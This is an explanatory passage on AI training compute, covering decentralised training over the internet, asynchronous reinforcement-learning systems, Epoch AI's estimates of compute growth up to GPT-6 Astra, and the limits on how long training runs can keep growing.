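The company Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. Up to 14 servers, each with eight H100s, trained for about 38 minutes (100 steps) at a time, then spent 7 minutes exchanging their weight changes as 8-bit numbers. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used scattered machines to improve an existing model by reinforcement learning, but it trained INTELLECT-3 on a central cluster.

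Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a much larger model, with 72 billion parameters, on 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with a suitable server, normally one with eight of NVIDIA's B200 GPUs, could join. Participants exchanged changes every 30 steps and compressed them heavily. In each block of 4,096 numbers, they sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for the value and 12 for the position:

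$$\frac{4{,}096 \times 32\ \text{bits}}{64 \times (2 + 12)\ \text{bits}} \approx 146$$

This cut each upload from 288 gigabytes to about 2. Each server kept the changes it had not sent and added most of them to the next round's, so small changes that built up in a consistent direction were eventually sent.

Participants in an open run can also send useless or harmful changes, so a checking program tested whether each change reduced the loss on a sample of text. To catch participants who copied others' work, it also compared the improvement on their assigned data with the improvement on other data. A blockchain system rewarded useful changes.

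Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on the knowledge test MMLU, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B. On the common-sense test HellaSwag, it scored 80.6%, compared with Llama 2's 84.3%. Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, after training it on different data and nearly twice as many tokens, so the scores can't show how much the slow links reduced Covenant-72B's quality.

### Agora

INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B needed servers that could hold a whole replica of the model. Agora, which the company Pluralis Research described in July 2026, lets people contribute a single consumer GPU. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (*Agora*, 2026) used it to train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens.

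Agora splits the model into seven pipeline stages. Each GPU holds one stage, and many GPUs hold copies of the same one. Coordinating programs, which need no GPU, send each piece of text through one GPU per stage, then run the backward pass through the same GPUs in reverse order. They give more work to faster GPUs and skip those that don't respond. A GPU stores nothing between the two passes and repeats its forward computation when the backward pass arrives, so another machine can easily replace it if it leaves.

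An ordinary pipeline would send hundreds of megabits between stages for each micro-batch. Agora reduces this about a hundredfold by restricting the activations that pass between stages to a small subspace. For example, if every token's list of 4,096 numbers is a combination of the same 40 patterns, a GPU can send 40 coefficients and the next stage can reconstruct the list.

Once the GPUs holding the same stage have together processed 2,048 sequences, each updates its weights using only its own gradients. Every 20 steps, they average a small, fixed fraction of their weights in the background, which keeps the copies similar without stopping training. A new GPU usually starts with an outdated copy. For 400 steps it only receives averages, and for another 100 it also computes gradients to prepare its optimiser. After that, its weights are included in the average.

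The run lasted 40 days and had 330 contributing machines, most of them with consumer GPUs. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Per unit of available computing power, Agora processed 63% as many tokens as a central H100 cluster, and the loss stayed close to that of a central run. But its speed of 170,000 tokens per second amounts to only about $9\times10^{15}$ useful FLOP/s, roughly what Meta got from 22 H100s. The run also depended on Pluralis's own machines, which did all the averaging because their connections were more reliable. In tests with a smaller model, training got worse when fewer than about 85% of the GPUs took part in the averaging.

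### The distance to the frontier

Covenant-72B appears to be the largest model trained over the internet so far. The $6ND$ formula gives these estimates of training compute:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | $2.6\times10^{22}$ |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | $6\times10^{22}$ |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | $2.9\times10^{23}$ |
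| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | $4.8\times10^{23}$ |
| Llama 3 405B, for comparison | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | $3.8\times10^{25}$ |

Llama 3 405B, released in 2024, used 80 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of newer frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4.

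Up to then, the gap had been closing, as the largest internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up after about five and a half years, in 2031. But the published runs of 2026 fall well short of 20-fold growth. Growth at that rate from Consilience would require a run of about $6\times10^{24}$ FLOP by the end of 2026, 12 times Covenant-72B's total.

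Epoch AI considers much larger training runs over the internet technically feasible and sees the supply of chips as the main limit. The largest active network Epoch AI found had about 1/300 of the useful speed of a frontier data centre. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, reached $2.4\times10^{18}$ FLOP/s at its peak. At that speed, 100 days of training would provide about $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP, half of what Llama 3 405B used. Training at even this scale would matter for regulation, because rules enforced by monitoring large data centres would miss any model trained this way.

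Bitcoin suggests that training over the internet could reach a much larger scale. The Bitcoin network contains about $30 billion of equipment, and Epoch AI estimates that the same investment in AI chips could support a training run of $3\times10^{27}$ FLOP. However, Bitcoin miners bought their equipment because the network pays them. An internet training project would need a comparable source of income to attract as much hardware, and would compete for chips with companies that can use them more efficiently in their own data centres.

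## Scaling up reinforcement learning

In pretraining, the text exists before the run starts. In reinforcement learning (RL), which usually comes afterwards, the model produces its own training data by attempting tasks such as maths problems and programming exercises. One round works like this:

1. Some chips, the generators, run the model and produce several attempts at each task.
2. A grader scores the attempts. It might compare a final answer with the correct one, or run tests on a piece of code.
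3. A trainer updates the parameters to make the better attempts more likely.
4. The generators load the new parameters.

The trainer usually compares attempts at the same task. If four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so the first has an advantage of 0.75 and the others −0.25. The update makes the first attempt's tokens more likely and the others' less likely. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

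Generation takes up about 80% of the time in reasoning tasks, according to Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training*. The trainer can process all the tokens of an attempt at once, but a generator has to produce them one by one, because each depends on those before it. For every new token, the chips read all the model's weights, at 2 bytes each, and do only about 2 FLOP with each weight. That is about 1 FLOP per byte, while an H100 needs about 295 to keep its arithmetic units busy. Generating many attempts at once helps, since the chips can read the weights once for all of them, but spreading a fixed number of attempts over more chips undoes the benefit. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes 5 to 20% utilisation for RL and 15 to 35% for pretraining.

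### Waiting for the slowest attempt

Attempts also vary enormously in length. Slides for *AReaL*, an RL system from Tsinghua University and Ant Group, give the example of a batch in which most attempts take ten minutes but one takes two hours. In a synchronous system, training can't start until the last attempt is finished. With four GPUs, one attempt on each and ten minutes of training, the timeline looks like this (each column is ten minutes, G is generation, T is training and a dot is idle time):

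```
GPU 1   G . . . . . . . . . . . T
GPU 2   G . . . . . . . . . . . T
GPU 3   G . . . . . . . . . . . T
GPU 4   G G G G G G G G G G G G T
```

The GPUs are idle 63% of the time. Some systems train on one batch while generating the next, but each batch still waits for its slowest attempt. *Laminar* (2025) points out that adding GPUs doesn't shorten this wait.

### Learning from outdated attempts

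AReaL removes the wait by letting the generators run continuously. *AREAL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes using three quarters of the GPUs for generation and the rest for training, which starts whenever enough attempts have finished. In the example above, three GPUs would each generate for all 13 columns, for a total of 39, compared with 15 in the synchronous version.

After each update, the generators pause, load the new parameters, recompute the stored keys and values of their unfinished attempts, and continue generating. A long attempt can therefore contain parts written by several versions of the model. By the time the trainer uses it, the model may have changed again.

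AReaL limits how outdated, or stale, the attempts can get. It starts a new attempt only if

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n-1}{B} \right\rfloor \le i + \eta$$

where $n$ is the number of attempts so far, including the new one, $B$ is the number per batch, $i$ is the number of updates so far and $\eta$ is the maximum staleness. With 512 attempts per batch, 10 updates and a maximum staleness of 4, $n$ can be at most 7,680. The trainer has already used 5,120 of those, so up to five batches can be in progress or waiting. With $\eta = 0$ there can be only one, and the system is synchronous again.

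Stale attempts also need a correction. PPO, a popular RL method, limits how far one update can change a token's probability, typically to about 20%. Suppose an old version of the model chose a token with a probability of 0.20, and later updates have raised this to 0.30. Ordinary PPO measures the limit from the old version, so the upper limit is 0.24. The current probability is already above that, so good attempts with this token no longer raise it, while bad attempts still lower it towards its old value.

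AReaL instead measures the limit from the model as it was just before the update, so the probability can rise to 0.36. It also multiplies the token's contribution by $0.30/0.20 = 1.5$, because the recent model would choose the token 1.5 times as often as the old one did. For a token with advantage $A$, the trainer maximises

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{recent}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\,\min\big(uA,\ \operatorname{clip}(u,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big), \qquad u = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{recent}}}$$

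where each $\pi$ is the probability that a version of the model gives to the token, $\epsilon$ is the limit, and clip keeps $u$ within it.

Fu and colleagues tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows its scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

| Maximum staleness | Ordinary PPO | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (synchronous) | 42.0% | – |
| 1 | 41.8% | 42.1% |
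| 4 | 23.3% | 42.2% |
| 8 | 35.7% | 41.0% |
| 16 | 35.8% | 38.7% |
| No limit | 34.0% | 36.9% |

The correction works well up to a staleness of about 8. Without it, a staleness limit of 4 did much worse than a limit of 16, so chance probably affected some of these runs.

AReaL trained the small model in 14.8 hours, compared with 41.0 for its synchronous version and 33.6 for verl, a widely used synchronous system. The headline speed-up of 2.77 times is relative to AReaL's synchronous version. For a model with 32 billion parameters, AReaL was only 1.5 times as fast as verl.

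Later systems differ in when they load new parameters. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one in which each generator finishes its current small batch before loading them, which avoids both the recomputation and the mixed attempts. Discarding some of the finished attempts that pile up before training can also reduce staleness, but *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) warns that this can bias training towards short, easy examples.

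### Shared or separate chips

Synchronous systems usually alternate between generation and training on the same chips. Each switch requires rearranging the model across the chips, because the best way to divide it differs between generation and training. Asynchronous systems need separate chips for the two jobs because both run at once. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a newer RL system that will not start a fully asynchronous run on shared chips.

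When generation and training run on separate chips, engineers have to guess how many each job needs. Fu and colleagues found that a 75–25 split was faster than an equal one, but the best split depends on the length of the attempts, which changes during training. Separate chips also make the data staler, because generation continues during each update. *KnitTrans* (2026) reports an average staleness about one step higher than on shared chips. A compromise is to have some chips only generate while others do both jobs.

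Sending new parameters to the generators takes little time compared with an RL step, which can last minutes or hours. Chen and colleagues did it in less than 10 seconds for a model with 235 billion parameters. Generators also don't exchange gradients, so RL is better suited than pretraining to scattered machines like those Prime Intellect used for INTELLECT-2.

### Restarting only what failed

Systems built for pretraining, such as ByteDance's ByteRobust, restart the whole job when a machine fails. In RL, this can throw away hours of work on unfinished attempts. Chen and colleagues built RobustRL, which restarts only the part that failed.

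If a generator fails, RobustRL passes its work to other generators, and a replacement generator copies the latest parameters from one of them. If a trainer machine fails, all the trainers restart, but the generators keep working. A generator machine replaces the broken trainer machine, so the system needs no idle spares. RobustRL saves a checkpoint at every step, so the restarted trainers have the same parameters as the generators. Each save stalls the trainers for less than five seconds.

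Failures are harder to detect in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, because a healthy generator may sit idle while it waits for a tool such as a code sandbox. RobustRL therefore checks whether an idle generator still responds before replacing it. It checks trainers only during the training phase, and treats five minutes without matrix arithmetic as a sign of failure.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on a cluster of 256 GPUs, shutting down the trainers once every ten steps. With an 8-billion-parameter model, effective training time was over 80%, compared with 60% for ByteRobust. Across the tests, total training time was 8.4 to 17.4% shorter. Real failures would be much rarer on a cluster of this size, so the gain would be smaller. The gain could matter more on thousands of GPUs with long coding tasks.

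### Predicting the results of longer runs

Developers of pretrained models use small runs to predict the results of large ones. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to do the same for RL in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA's GB200. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the success rate $R$ after an amount of compute $C$:

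$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{b}}$$

$R_0$ is the success rate at the start, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and $b$ sets how steep the curve is. A model with a starting rate of 20%, a ceiling of 60%, a midpoint of 5,000 GPU-hours and $b = 1$ would reach 40% after 5,000 GPU-hours, 47% after 10,000, 52% after 20,000 and 58% after 100,000.

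For a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the success rate up to 100,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the result at 45,000. Three runs of the same recipe gave success-rate ceilings within about 0.02 of each other.

These predictions extend a run by only a factor of two or three, and they concern new maths problems from the same dataset the model trained on. The longest run was also small by frontier standards. It used roughly $10^{23}$ FLOP, a few hundred times less than Llama 3 405B, assuming a peak of about $2.5\times10^{15}$ FLOP/s per GPU and Epoch AI's range for utilisation.

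The curves are still useful for comparing methods, because some methods that lead early have lower ceilings. The precision of the model's last layer was surprisingly important. Generators and trainers use different GPU routines, so they round differently and compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorts the ratios in the update. Computing the last layer in 32 bits raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of the recipe, though it made little difference to the final version for the 8-billion-parameter model. One asynchronous method generated attempts in whole batches, while another generated them continuously and sent new parameters to the generators after every update. The continuous method reached about the same ceiling sooner, and worked best with a maximum staleness of 8.

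Work from 2026 supports short-range predictions but casts doubt on the S-curve's ceiling. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and another on mathematics and coding. They fitted both the S-curve and a formula with no ceiling, in which each doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score. Both matched the first 200 steps almost perfectly. As training continued to nearly twice the compute, the maths-only model followed the formula without a ceiling more closely, while the other model levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but not for coding or planning.

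*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) explains that researchers can't reliably estimate a run's ceiling until the run gets close to it. Only the paper's 20-million-parameter models had enough data to fit the full S-curve. Longer-range prediction may be possible in simpler settings. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports accurate predictions across a hundredfold increase in compute for programs that play two video games.

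### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Until late 2024, RL and the other stages after pretraining, together called post-training, used little compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the usual ratio of pretraining compute to post-training compute at about 100 to 1. Khatri and colleagues report that RL for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a reasoning model from January 2025, took 100,000 GPU-hours, 3.75% as many as pretraining. They also report that OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

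When post-training takes up 1% of the compute, tripling it adds only 2% to the total. Epoch AI estimates that tripling post-training compute with the new reasoning methods helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and that these methods could match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training performs as well as one that used to need $200 million of pretraining and the same amount of post-training. The tenfold figure is rough and varies between benchmarks.

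Anthropic's data also show how much capability can improve without better pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's pretraining losses. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Test settings varied between models, so small gaps mean little.

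OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but a larger model takes more compute to generate each attempt, and OpenAI would have needed more experiments and training tasks. It was also short of time, because Anthropic's models were better at coding. It was also hard to spare the GPUs for a bigger pretraining run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A run of $10^{27}$ FLOP, which the earlier GPT trend implied for GPT-5, would have used around half of them for three months.

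OpenAI therefore scaled up post-training on a smaller model for GPT-5. It has not published the training compute for GPT-5 or GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's final training run very likely used less than GPT-4.5's. OpenAI's total research compute probably still rose, since its projected spending on it grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

### The share of compute in 2026

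Scaling up post-training could not stay cheap for long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1% to 100% of pretraining compute in eight months, after which scaling it further would cost as much as scaling pretraining. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), the coding company Cursor disclosed that its Composer 1.5 model used more compute for RL than for pretraining the base model. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) compares the situation in RL to pretraining in early 2023, when cost was putting pretraining out of reach for many researchers.

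The share of training compute that goes to RL is mostly unknown for the largest developers. Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP, which is 2.6 times Llama 3 405B's total. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that this figure includes RL, but Anthropic did not say how much of the compute went into each stage. Older figures may be a poor guide to what RL can do with a given amount of compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* describes the public data on RL scaling as thin and argues that RL has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3.

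## How fast training compute has grown

Companies that disclose little about their RL usually disclose little about the rest of their training compute. Most figures for recent models are outside estimates, and most of those come from Epoch AI's database of more than 3,700 models.

### Estimating training compute

Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main methods for estimating training compute. If a developer has published enough about a model's design and data, Epoch AI counts the operations, using $6ND$ for most language models. Otherwise, it multiplies the number of chips, the training time, the peak speed of each chip and the utilisation.

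OpenAI disclosed, for example, that its image model iGPT-L took about 2,500 days of computing time on V100 GPUs. A V100 has a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, and Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation:

$$2{,}500 \times 86{,}400\ \text{s} \times 1.25\times10^{14}\ \text{FLOP/s} \times 0.3 \approx 8.1\times10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Developers rarely publish their utilisation, so anyone estimating training compute usually has to guess it. *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, recommended 30% for language models. Epoch AI now considers 30 to 50% typical of large runs, so a wrong guess within that range changes the compute estimate by less than a factor of two.

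The two methods can agree well. Meta used 1.72 million A100 GPU-hours to train Llama 2 70B, which Epoch AI converts to $7.7\times10^{23}$ FLOP at 40% utilisation. The model has 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, so $6ND$ gives $8.4\times10^{23}$ FLOP, which is 9% higher.

Some developers publish too little for either method. Epoch AI can then estimate training compute from test scores. It fits curves to the scores of models with known training compute and finds how much compute would explain the new model's results. This overestimates the compute of a model trained with better methods than the others, so the comparison should use models of similar efficiency. The estimates also can't be used to study how compute affects test scores, because they already assume a relationship between the two.

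Epoch AI labels its estimates by confidence. It expects the true value to lie within a factor of 3 of a "confident" estimate 90% of the time, within a factor of 10 of a "likely" one and within a factor of 31 of a "speculative" one. The estimate for GPT-4, about $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP, is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports. According to leaked data cited by Transformer, OpenAI used around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. At peak speed, those chips would have done about $6.4\times10^{25}$ FLOP in 95 days, so the estimate implies 31% utilisation. If the leak is right, the estimate is much more accurate than the "speculative" label suggests.

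The database counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one. Part of the measured growth therefore comes from switching to less precise arithmetic, which gave an eightfold gain over ten years, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*.

Missing compute estimates are a bigger problem than imprecise ones. Our World in Data counts 1,102 "notable" models in the database. A model can qualify as notable by, for example, setting a new state of the art or having many users. About half have no compute estimate, including many of the newest leading models.

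### Growth rates for different groups of models

Since 2010, the training compute of notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year. The training compute of frontier language models, those among the five largest at their release, has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six, according to Epoch AI. Over ten years, fivefold annual growth produces 4.5 times as much compute as 4.3-fold growth.

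In 2024, Epoch AI tested how much the estimated growth rate depends on the models and dates in the sample. The first and last rows of the table give the current estimates, and the other rows come from that analysis.

| Models | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010–2026 | 4.3× |
| Ten largest at release | 2010–2024 | 5.3× |
| Ten largest at release | 2018–2024 | 3.3× |
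| The same without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | 2018–2024 | 4.2× |
| All notable language models | 2017–2024 | 9.5× |
| Ten largest language models at release | mid-2020–2024 | 5.0× |
| Five largest language models at release | 2020–2026 | 5× |

The two AlphaGo programs, which played the board game Go, used most of their compute on simulated games. They were so large for their time that including them makes growth in the following years look slow. The 9.5-fold growth of language models, by contrast, overstates the trend, because these models were small compared with the largest AI systems in 2017 and had caught up by about 2020. Developers could increase compute that fast only while their models were catching up.

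Growth at the frontier also seems to have slowed around 2018, though the date and size of the slowdown depend on how the trend is fitted. Epoch AI suggests, though not confidently, that early experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could scale them up quickly, but that runs beyond about $10^{22}$ FLOP needed large dedicated clusters.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

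Epoch AI has also divided the growth since 2018 into its parts, using models that were among the ten largest at release.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 27% |

The factors multiply, so each factor's share of the growth is calculated from logarithms. Together, the three rates give 3.6-fold growth a year, less than the 4.2-fold growth measured directly. The figures differ because developers disclose different details and each rate comes from a different set of models. For models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3-fold a year.

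Using more chips contributes most to the growth in training compute, and its share rises to 48% among the five largest models. Rahman, in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*, compares a Google system that trained on 800 GPUs in 2016 with Llama 3.1 405B, which used 16,384 in 2024. The number of GPUs grew about 1.5-fold a year over that period. It then grew more than twofold a year, reaching 100,000 for GPT-6 Astra about two years later.

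Run length has grown a little more slowly in recent years. Epoch AI found that it has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 among language models that ranked in the top five by size when released.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports that it was OpenAI's largest training run and the first to use more than 100,000 chips for pretraining. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed the number of GPUs in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, but would not discuss the model's size or design. Without the model's size, we can't use $6ND$ to estimate its training compute.

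Epoch AI's estimate is about $9.4\times10^{26}$ FLOP, the highest in its database and 25 times the figure for Llama 3 405B. A rough calculation can show whether this is plausible. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026), NVIDIA's chief executive identified the hardware as Grace Blackwell systems with 72 GPUs on each NVLink network. Their GPUs have a peak of about $2.5\times10^{15}$ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Purely as an illustration, suppose that OpenAI used exactly 100,000 of them at 40% utilisation:

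$$10^5 \times 2.5\times10^{15} \times 0.4 = 10^{20}\ \text{FLOP/s}, \qquad \frac{9.4\times10^{26}}{10^{20}} = 9.4\times10^{6}\ \text{s} \approx 109\ \text{days}$$

For a much larger future cluster of the same chips, Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation and about twice this peak speed, which matches 8-bit arithmetic. Under those assumptions, Astra's run would have taken 73 days. Both estimates are normal lengths for a large run.

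The calculation can rule out little more than gross errors. A 60-day run in 16 bits at 30% utilisation would use $3.9\times10^{26}$ FLOP, while a 150-day run in 8 bits at 40% would use $2.6\times10^{27}$. OpenAI may also have used other chips for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI may have started from the same public chip count, in which case the agreement is not independent evidence.

### Why the record has grown more slowly than the trend

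GPT-4 came out in March 2023, about three and a half years before Astra. In that time, the record for training compute rose from $2\times10^{25}$ to $9.4\times10^{26}$ FLOP, a 47-fold increase, or about threefold a year. At fivefold a year, it would have reached about $5\times10^{27}$ FLOP.

The choice of endpoints explains some of the difference. Before Astra, the largest known run was that of Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP. Using Epoch AI's estimates and the models' release dates, growth between records looks like this:

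| From | To | Increase | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 67× | 4.5× |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Grok 4 (July 2025) | 25× | 4.0× |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 1.9× | 1.7× |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 47× | 3.0× |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 3,100× | 3.6× |

Growth measured up to Grok 4 is within the interval for the fitted trend. The 1.7-fold figure is weak evidence of a slowdown because it covers only 14 months and rests on two uncertain estimates. If Astra had used $2\times10^{27}$ FLOP, growth since Grok 4 would have been 3.3-fold a year.

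Release dates are also imperfect endpoints, because training can end months earlier. Brockman says GPT-4 finished training around August 2022, seven months before its release. Unless the gap for Astra was at least as long, measuring from the end of training for both models would show even slower growth.

The choice of models probably matters more. The fitted trend follows the five largest models, and the other four can gain on the leader. If the record triples in a year while the compute of the four models behind it grows sixfold, the group's average growth is 5.2-fold. Something like this happened after GPT-4, the first model above $10^{25}$ FLOP. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above that level by June 2025, but by its count no model passed $10^{26}$ FLOP until Grok 3 in February 2025.

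GPT-3 also used far more training compute than most other language models in 2020. Epoch AI estimates that the top-five trend has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, three times the growth from GPT-3 to Astra. A trend line that rose at that rate and ended at Astra would have started in 2020 at about $9\times10^{22}$ FLOP, less than a third of what GPT-3 used.

Because some estimates are missing, the measured growth could be too low or too high. A developer may have trained a larger model than Astra without disclosing enough for an estimate. But even a run twice as large, released at the same time, would raise the growth since GPT-4 only to 3.7-fold a year. A leading model can also have an unusually small training run, as GPT-5 very likely did compared with GPT-4.5. If models like this are missing, including them could lower the fitted trend.

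Errors in the two estimates are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Growth would have been fivefold a year if GPT-4 had used only $3.5\times10^{24}$ FLOP, but that would mean a utilisation of 5 or 6% if the leaked chip count and duration are right. It would also have been fivefold if Astra had used $5\times10^{27}$ FLOP, but that would take 100,000 GPUs about 20 months in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, or 10 months in 8-bit.

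The record may well have grown more slowly because GPT-4's training run was already long. From GPT-4 to Astra, the number of chips rose about fourfold and each chip's peak 16-bit speed rose eightfold. Together, these account for about a 32-fold increase in compute, leaving only about 1.5-fold for longer runs and everything else. If run length had grown 1.53-fold a year from GPT-4's 95 days, Astra would have trained for more than 400 days. OpenAI had much less to gain from extending its runs than developers whose earlier runs had lasted a few weeks.

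Training compute for the leading group has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. For the largest single run, yearly growth of three- to fourfold fits the estimates better.

### Utilisation as clusters grew

Better software, which one popular account credits with making this growth possible, could have directly added only a limited amount of compute. Utilisation can't exceed 100%, so a run that starts at 20% can gain at most a factor of five, while record training compute has grown about 3,100-fold since GPT-3.

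The actual gain has been smaller. Among the 22 models with usable figures, Epoch AI found that utilisation rose by 1.1-fold a year, with an interval from 1.0 to 1.2. That would make it responsible for about 7% of the growth in training compute, and possibly none. Published figures for well-known runs suggest that most of the improvement came early:

| Model | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | up to 10,000 V100 | 21% |
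| PaLM, 2022 | 6,144 TPU v4 | 46% |
| Llama 2 70B, 2023 | about 1,000 A100 | 42% |
| Llama 3 405B, 2024 | 16,384 H100 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | 2,048 H800 | 39–44% |

The GPT-3 utilisation figure is an estimate from Google's 2022 PaLM paper. From GPT-3 to Llama 3 405B, utilisation roughly doubled while training compute rose more than 120-fold. Utilisation has been flat or slightly lower since PaLM, and the Beam model's 21% on B300s in 2026 is no better than GPT-3's.

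Keeping utilisation flat as a cluster grows takes a lot of work. When Narayanan and colleagues quadrupled the number of GPUs, the useful work done by each GPU fell by more than two thirds with ZeRO alone, but by about a tenth with tensor and pipeline parallelism. Software that restarts only the failed replica also saves much of the time that full restarts would waste on the largest clusters.

Epoch AI's breakdown doesn't capture software's contribution. It attributes the growth to the added chips, although many of them would have been wasted with older software. It also counts a switch to 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic as an increase in chip speed, even though developers could use those formats only after they found ways to keep training stable.

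Developers could not have used such large clusters without new software, but most of the extra compute came from the chips that companies bought. General-purpose frameworks were only part of that software. Specialised systems such as Megatron-LM and GSPMD, along with developers' own code, handled much of the splitting of models across chips.

It is harder to tell whether utilisation has stayed as high at 100,000 chips. OpenAI has not published a figure for Astra, and calculating one from the compute estimate requires knowing how long the run lasted. A run of $9.4\times10^{26}$ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic on 100,000 GPUs could have taken three and a half months at 40% utilisation or seven months at 20%.

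## How long training compute can keep growing

If the record for training compute grew fivefold a year from GPT-6 Astra's estimated $9.4\times10^{26}$ FLOP, it would pass $5\times10^{29}$ by September 2030. Growth that fast requires longer training runs, more and better chips, and far more money and electricity. These sources of growth will probably reach their limits at different times, starting with the length of runs.

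### Why runs stop getting longer

Chips and training methods improve while a run is under way, so a run that starts later can use better ones. Suppose a developer has fixed a model's release date, and the run before it lasts $T$ years. If better chips and methods together multiply the value of a day's training by $g$ each year, the run achieves as much as a run of length

$$\frac{T}{g^{T}}$$

would with the technology available on the release date. This is largest when $T = 1/\ln g$. Epoch AI estimates that the chip performance a dollar buys rises 1.35-fold a year, and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result threefold a year. That makes $g$ about 4.05 and the best length 0.715 years, or 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. At the current growth of 1.4-fold a year, leading runs would reach this length around May 2027, though the interval runs from August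 2025 to September 2029.

Run length makes little difference near the optimum. By the same formula, runs of six months and of a year both achieve about 94% of the maximum, so developers have little to gain from going beyond six months. The leading developer may also reach the optimal length later than the trend suggests. If Astra trained for 73 to 109 days, as the rough calculations in the previous section suggest, OpenAI could still make its runs more than twice as long.

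Once runs stop getting longer, training compute grows about 3.6-fold a year ($5/1.4$) instead of fivefold, unless developers add chips faster to make up for it.

### A larger share of the chips

Even 3.6-fold growth is faster than the growth in chip supply. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Leading developers can outgrow the supply for a time by taking a larger share of it.

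At the end of 2025, frontier labs still had plenty of room to increase their share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute, and that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half. The rest went to uses such as recommendation systems, image and video generation, and smaller developers' models.

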